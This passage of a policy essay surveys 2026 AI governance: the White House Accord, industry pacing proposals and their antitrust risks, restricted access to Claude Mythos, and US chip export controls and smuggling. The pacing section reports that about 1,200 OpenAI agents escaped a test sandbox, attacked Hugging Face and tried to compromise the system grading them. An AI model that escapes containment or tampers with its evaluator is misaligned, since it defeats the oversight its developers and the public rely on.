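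Pax Silica is non-binding, and some critics credit it with power that the United States already had. The Global's essay *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), also by Schoemaker, for example, describes it as deciding who may buy computing power. American export controls were restricting chip sales years before Pax Silica existed, and the United States can tighten them without asking its partners.

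Pax Silica could still give its members more power in markets that several of them supply. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some people call it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. One possible chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, whose main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Both countries are founding members of Pax Silica, so their governments could use it to agree to refuse the same buyer. The San Francisco Declaration reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each country's own policies. That cooperation could develop into joint refusals, but the declaration doesn't require them.

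### Broad forums or narrow ones

The usual objection to broad forums is that they can agree only on what their least willing member will accept. BRICS shows how this can happen even with just 11 members. Seven of them, including China, Russia and Brazil, have joined WAICO, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have not. In its September 2026 declaration, BRICS welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which China had founded on the eve of that conference. Sytnik attributes the omission to the lack of a common position.

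Breadth can't be the main reason for weak AI texts, though, because narrow forums have produced weak ones too. The G7 code is voluntary, and ten friendly countries in San Francisco agreed on little more than definitions and working groups. A broader group, made up of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the United States, Japan and other non-members, negotiated a legally binding AI convention that opened for signature in 2024. The convention is stronger on paper, but it exempts national security and leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

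A better explanation, from Chatham House, is that the major players don't want binding limits. Countries that hope AI will make them rich dislike regulation, and rivals can't trust each other to keep to limits on military AI. Better-designed summits won't change this, so Chatham House thinks rapid progress may have to wait until a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

Leicht is similarly sceptical. Before WAICO existed, he argued that no major power had much to gain from a preventive agreement. He also expected a Chinese-led effort to fail without strong American support, since middle powers would not want to risk their access to American chips and models. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam have since joined WAICO. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which rely heavily on American technology for their AI plans, have stayed out, so he may have been right about the countries with the most to lose.

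Narrow forums have trouble with legitimacy because outsiders had no part in making rules that may affect them. They can also miss risks. A G7 group, for example, may know a great deal about training frontier models but very little about how those models answer medical questions in Hausa, or how a data centre affects the water supply of a dry region. Consulting outsiders would help, but they would have less reason to share what they know if members could ignore it.

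If Chatham House is right about crises, governments may write the first serious rules in a few days, and those that are unprepared or excluded will have to accept the result. Officials who already know the subject and each other would have a large advantage. Broad forums could give more countries such officials, even if their declarations achieve nothing. The UN's new network for building AI skills, with centres nominated in more than twenty countries, will probably help more countries develop these officials than signing another summit declaration would.

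## Agreements among AI companies and with the White House

The governments in these forums have mostly signed declarations about a technology that private companies build. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed their own declaration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump at the White House. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

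Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several executives who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed.

### What the six companies promised

The text fills one page, and most of its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to put four layers of checks around its frontier models:

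1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

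A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor that reads its paperwork for a week, even if another company's auditor spends months examining its training runs.

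The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". These meetings could turn the Accord into a closed forum, because the signatories agreed that it may make sense to make these steps law over time. A startup could then have to meet standards that six of its competitors wrote. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the text purports to cover everyone who trains or deploys frontier models. Companies that deploy such models far outnumber the few that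 train them.

It's too early to know whether the signatories will comply. The best available comparison is with the voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden, mostly in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average score was 53%. This probably understates compliance somewhat, since companies may do more than they disclose, but it doesn't suggest that signing an agreement with the White House is enough to make companies comply.

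Internal teams also have an obvious weakness, since executives can overrule them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that received those warnings directly might have acted on them, so the fourth layer could matter more than the second.

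The government had been moving towards a larger role. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system in which officials could examine frontier models before their release. The framework for these reviews was secret, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged the president to publish it and criticised a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. When reviews are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat a small developer the same way as Google. The Accord gives officials even less to do than the voluntary system, and Crowell & Moring read it as a step away from a larger government role.

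### Calls to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". Seventeen days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had asked for much more, proposing that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and in July OpenAI had lost control of a large group of its own AI agents.

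That incident happened during a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from their closed test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with better skills could take over the whole internet.

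His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

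The US and Chinese governments, which matter most, were less keen. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals a few hours apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the stricter parts, under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using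 a much more capable model to develop its successor.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The main test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal gives governments no specific role. It also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, and what would happen to those that don't.

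OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text consists of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave the token that actually came at position i a probability of pᵢ. Its perplexity is then

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives each a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

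Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that they split text into tokens differently. Two models could give a text the same overall probability while one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has about 6.5, although it's no better at predicting the text. Measuring per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

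The measure also misses some kinds of progress, including gains from step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, a form of training that can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. The limit would barely slow a company that already gets most of its progress that way.

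### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The usual example is a price-fixing cartel, but Holland & Knight warns that a court could also see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

A good motive may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they agreed to delay their models and defended the agreement on safety grounds.

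Existing law partly protects AI companies that cooperate. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms instead of condemning it automatically, and companies that notify the authorities face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Two companies that jointly developed a better way of monitoring AI agents could probably use this law. An agreement not to train a larger model before July would be much harder to describe as joint research.

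Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they don't oppose safety talks themselves and propose a way to structure them. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors whether safety cooperation needs special protection or whether existing principles can distinguish genuine cooperation from collusion.

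Existing antitrust principles probably already allow companies to share ordinary safety information. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could share information about cyber threats without antitrust problems if they did it properly, and no exemption was necessary. A company that discovers a new way for agents to escape a test environment could warn its rivals on the same basis. Release dates and training schedules are different, because rivals could use them to avoid competing.

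A car industry case shows why regulators worry about agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean it better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. AI companies that agree on a common safety standard could likewise agree that none of them needs to exceed it.

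On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They argue that antitrust law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

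The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the other executives endorsed Amodei's essay. They also point to a July statement in which senior staff of several AI companies argued that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026)). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

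On the public evidence, this looks like a difficult case to win. Agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to delay a product, and Altman's specific promise that day was to admit independent evaluators. OpenAI did pause the training of its most capable models in September, but its own safety and security problems gave it a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they obtained private messages about schedules. The suit was eleven weeks old in early December, and antitrust class actions usually take years. There was more than one such suit by late October, according to Crowell & Moring.

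Even a waiver from the federal agencies would not have prevented this lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can sue when the government chooses not to. Congress would have to pass a law to protect a pacing agreement fully. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, contains many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Each company can meet those duties without talking to its rivals. Allowing companies to set a common pace would be a separate and much more controversial step.

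### How coordination could entrench the leaders

Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms, but a size threshold can change who bears them. Take again a rule that requires $20 million a year in tests and audits, and compare a version for every developer with one that applies only above $500 million in revenue:

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
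| $50 million | 40% of revenue | None |
| $400 million | 5% | None |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The threshold solves the problem for the smallest firm but doesn't help the $600 million firm, which still pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. It also penalizes some growing firms, since a company that grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend all of its additional revenue on compliance. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing the duties in gradually.

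California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses such a threshold, applying its heaviest duties only to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. The Accord sets no numerical threshold, so the signatories could propose one at their meetings, knowing exactly which competitors it would cover.

The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on the form it takes. Take an invented scale on which the leading company's best model scores 100, a rival's scores 80, and both normally gain 20 points a year:

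| Rule | Leader after two years | Rival after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 140 | 120 |
| Everyone progresses at half speed | 120 | 100 |
| Nobody may exceed 110 | 110 | 110 |

At half speed the gap stays the same, but the rival needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's present level. Under a fixed limit the rival catches up completely, so a leading company that wanted only to protect its position would be foolish to ask for one. But OpenAI's limits aren't fixed, because a company can exceed them by demonstrating its safeguards. If only the leader could do this, after two years it would score 140 and its rival 110, and the gap would have grown from 20 points to 30.

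A lot then depends on how companies have to demonstrate safeguards. If the accepted method were a monitoring tool that works only with one company's way of training, its rivals would have to adopt that way of training or stay below the limit. This could happen without anyone intending it, because engineers naturally write tests for the systems they know.

Regular meetings could also give participants information that others lack, such as which safety methods failed and when a competitor expects its next model. OpenAI has avoided part of this problem by publishing its perplexity figures, even though they are commercially sensitive.

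The loss of competitive pressure is the hardest effect to judge. A company that fears a rival's release next month may skip safety tests to get its own model out first. If both companies know that neither will release before spring, they can finish the tests, but they can also put off price cuts and improvements that customers want. Because both effects come from the same change, a court or regulator could not easily allow the safety benefit without the harm to customers.

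### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. A year later he praised the Accord and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But large companies could also shape a voluntary standard in their favour, with fewer people watching than when a state legislature debates a bill.

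The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same accusation about pacing. It argues that strict rules would destroy new companies that can't afford to comply, and suggests that open-weight models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, takes no money from AI companies but has received some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one customer has a strong reason not to upset it, which seems more worrying than METR's personal ties. Anthropic has at least given up some control over METR, since the company's *An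 update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says it can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him decide what to do about it, noting that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no developer would fall behind another, but smaller companies could reasonably take it as a promise to keep things as they are.

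The companies' main reply is that a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Companies are in the same assurance game as states. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that companies can exercise some caution on their own, but six weeks is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety research.

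A sincerely worried company and a company that wanted a cartel would therefore both ask rivals to slow down. The details of a proposal are better evidence of motives. A company interested only in keeping out competitors would have little reason to exempt small developers, yet Amodei defended the California law in 2025 partly because its revenue threshold exempted them. Such a company also would not want public agencies to have the power to block its own models. If Congress gave agencies that power with Anthropic's support, this would be a costly signal in Kydd's sense. Until then it is only a proposal, which a company can make without giving up much.

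Amodei also argues that the best method of pacing is regulation that covers every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. Unlike a private pact, a law gives outsiders a chance to object before the rules take effect, because legislators answer to voters and small developers can testify before a committee. A regulator can also apply the same test to companies that had no part in writing it. Capture is still possible, as the dozen companies behind TRIPS showed.

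The drawback of waiting for a law is the delay. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a day to say hello. If AI systems really could gain the ability to take over the internet within a year, companies might have to coordinate before Congress acts. They could reduce the risk to competition by publishing minutes of their meetings, not discussing schedules or prices, and letting smaller developers attend.

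The government has sometimes intervened in companies' decisions while it waited. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observes that the White House, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, has taken a regulatory approach to Anthropic after the company refused to remove protections on its technology. Refusing to sign a voluntary accord could have hurt a company in that position.

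### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

A single company can also exclude others by choosing its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

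Anthropic argued on security grounds that defenders needed a head start. Suppose it takes 60 days to repair a serious flaw in widely used software. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, attackers could have almost 60 days to exploit the flaw. If defenders get the model 90 days earlier, they can finish the repair before attackers get it. The argument holds only until another developer releases a model equally good at hacking, so it justifies a delay but not a permanent restriction.

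Outsiders shared in much of the benefit. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries where no organisation had access. Partners gained a more exclusive advantage when they used Mythos on their own private code. JPMorganChase could search its internal payment systems for flaws, while a bank in Nairobi with similar systems had to wait. Security companies among the partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could also learn to use the model before their smaller competitors.

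Anthropic chose the partners itself. All eleven were headquartered in the United States, and at least four (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. A neutral committee would probably have picked most of the same companies, because billions of people use their software, so the selection doesn't prove favouritism. But a committee might also have included a European bank or an Indian payment network.

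Governments reacted quickly. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the model, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability. In June, Trump issued an order on reviewing models before release, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks was a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. These steps mainly gave governments earlier information and access, and didn't give excluded companies a way to join.

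Anthropic later widened access. In November 2026 it released a new version and sold the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most customers are therefore no longer at a general disadvantage, and the restriction now mainly covers the skills that made the model dangerous. Anthropic still decides which applicants get access, although a law could give that decision to a public body and require it to publish its criteria and hear appeals.

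## Chip controls and mistrust between the United States and China

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips from China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sending a technology to named countries or buyers. The controls need the cooperation of the companies that sell chips, but not China's. Every state that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty signed the treaty first, whereas China has signed no agreement about AI chips. It would therefore break no promise by looking for other suppliers or building its own chips, and it has strong reasons to do so.

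### How American law reaches foreign factories

ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominate one step of chip production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear trade. Between 6 and 59 companies make each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Chip suppliers should therefore find it easier than nuclear suppliers to agree on whom to refuse.

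Two of these three companies aren't American, and the United States applies its export controls to them through its foreign direct product rule. If a foreign company makes certain products with American technology, software or machines, American law treats those products much like American exports. Suppose a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and asks TSMC in Taiwan to make it. TSMC needs an American licence because its factories use American machines, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a covered chip also stays under American jurisdiction after it is sold and a foreign company builds it into a server.

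The machines that make chips were harder to control, because the Netherlands and Japan also produce some of the most important ones. Both countries adopted their own restrictions in 2023 after American pressure. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted countries with similar controls of their own. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, because an ally could write its own restrictions or accept American ones, but it couldn't easily choose to have none.

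### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States ran a similar system during the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in 1950 to keep weapons and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China. It operated without a treaty. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of banned goods. A member that wanted to sell a banned item had to ask the others, and any one of them could block the sale.

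CoCom's members disagreed about how much trade to give up. CoCom at first restricted more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the Chinese market and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 over American objections, and most other members followed. By the 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member. Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), argues that the system worked better when the United States kept to the rules it wanted others to follow.

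Companies had reasons to cheat even when their governments didn't, because they got the revenue from a sale while the allies as a whole bore the cost. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale was worth about $17 million, which was tiny compared with what the American navy might have to spend to find those submarines again.

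CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on which goods to control, so Russia can block additions to the lists. Each member then decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's sale. A new CoCom might not have been possible even without Russia as a member, because the end of the Cold War had removed the common enemy. The United States built its chip controls with individual allies instead of through the Arrangement.

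### From the 2022 controls to the rules in force now

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | It tightens the performance limits and widens the list of countries that need a licence |
| December 2024 | It extends the controls to more foreign-made products |
| January 2025 | President Biden's government issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into three tiers |
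| May 2025 | President Trump's government announces that it won't enforce the tiers |
| January 2026 | It starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies and formally withdraws the tiers |

The United States revised its chip controls in 2023 partly because chips just below the first limits were still very useful. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a new measure based on performance density, along with licence requirements that effectively covered 43 countries.

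Commercial pressure then pushed toward looser controls, as it had under CoCom. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that selling the much more powerful H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS (2026)).

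The conditions are fairly strict as written. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau are capped at half the volume that goes to American users. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 200,000 to China. An independent laboratory must first test the chips in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through American customs. Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips the day before the new policy took effect, so the government now has a financial interest in sales it used to refuse on security grounds.

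The rule of 16 November 2026 tightened the controls again. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China, Russia or 20 other countries more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody will know until at least mid-February 2027 how many have complied.

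The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also lobbied for a law giving it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one.

### What the tiers meant for countries in the middle

The diffusion rule is the closest the United States has come to formally dividing the world by access to AI. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) counts 18 allies in the first tier, which had almost unrestricted access to chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and could expect to be refused chips. All other countries were in the second, which put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

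Each second-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027. These chips would have cost about $1.25 billion, less than a fifth of the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. The rule limited total processing power, so a country buying newer chips could import fewer of them, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s.

The cap would not have counted chips belonging to specially authorised companies, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies from first-tier countries could apply for one authorisation covering most of the world, while a Malaysian company had to apply for each country separately and show that it was cutting its supply links with China. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.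 Malaysia could therefore have ended up with many more than 49,901 chips, but foreign companies would probably have owned most of them.

The second tier included close allies such as Poland and the Baltic states, which are in NATO and had strongly supported American policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* objected that this fractured the EU's internal market. Harithas sees a political difference between a country that was never going to lead in AI and one that Washington doesn't allow to try.

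The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted that this two-tiered order would backfire. The prediction is untested because the United States never enforced the tiers. The Trump administration withdrew them partly because they would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (BIS (2025)).

Some of the inequality has come back in a narrower form. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, and the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is a higher risk that chips will end up in China. But companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence if they report their shipments monthly, so an American cloud company can expand in Johor faster than its Malaysian competitor. There is a real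 security reason for the exemption, because Washington can punish American companies more easily, but it also gives them an advantage in other countries' markets. Those countries had no vote on the exemption, though they can send comments until 19 January 2027.

### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Both figures rest partly on reports from sellers and middlemen, who may exaggerate.

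Court cases cover much smaller amounts. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. A federal investigation unsealed in December 2025 concerned H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by Harithas's figures, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, less than 5% of Grunewald and Fist's median for a single year. Prosecutors may know about many more.

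On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He did not say how many. The Los Angeles Times article *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he blamed leaks along a vast supply chain. The admission is credible because his company had good reason to play smuggling down.

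Huang's testimony about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, is less reliable. He once had a relationship with one of its former executives, whom American security services reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) notes that the company's general counsel had contradicted him a day earlier. The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025, after it was unable to carry out some inspections.

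Diplomacy can weaken enforcement as much as profit can. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had acted too late against Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The United States had reason to be careful, because China had restricted rare earth exports in 2025, cutting supplies to the United States and other countries. A country targeted by export controls can bargain over how strictly they are enforced if it controls supplies that others need.

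Other governments have reluctantly begun to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, so these governments may be cooperating more out of fear than agreement.

Export controls can make it hard to assemble 100,000 chips, but even perfect enforcement would miss uses that need only a few. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* cites a CNBC report that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Nvidia hasn't sold the A800 since 2023, and Chang Guang may have bought its chips legally.

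### Chinese chips and open-weight models

The controls hurt Chinese chipmakers, which make fewer and slower chips without the best foreign machines, but also help them, because Chinese customers who can't get the best foreign chips have to buy from them. Harithas judged in early 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was at least one to two generations behind in performance and manufacturing. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

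The American case for selling the H200 to China was partly that it would take customers away from Huawei, but there have been few orders so far. Bessent attributes this to China's wish to build its own chips, and adds that China is probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese companies that buy American chips have to worry that Washington will change the rules again, as it has almost every year.

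China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, so the controls don't account for all of its effort to develop a domestic chip industry. But they probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips they would earlier have rejected, and that willingness is harder to reverse than a licensing policy.

Open-weight models weaken exclusion more directly, because a country that can't train a frontier model can download one. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, about 4% of a second-tier country's allowance. Five days after the diffusion rule came out, the company released its R1 reasoning model for anyone to download. The rule encouraged such releases, since it restricted the trained parameters of advanced closed models but exempted those of published models. Harithas warned that second-tier countries would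 turn to open models and that China, as the most prolific contributor, could become their leader.

Chinese models were spreading quickly by then. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that Chinese models accounted for 17% of them over the preceding year, slightly more than American models. It isn't clear that the controls caused this, because Chinese companies also publish models to win users abroad, where many customers wouldn't trust a service run from China. The downloads also include those by curious students and automated systems, not just businesses.

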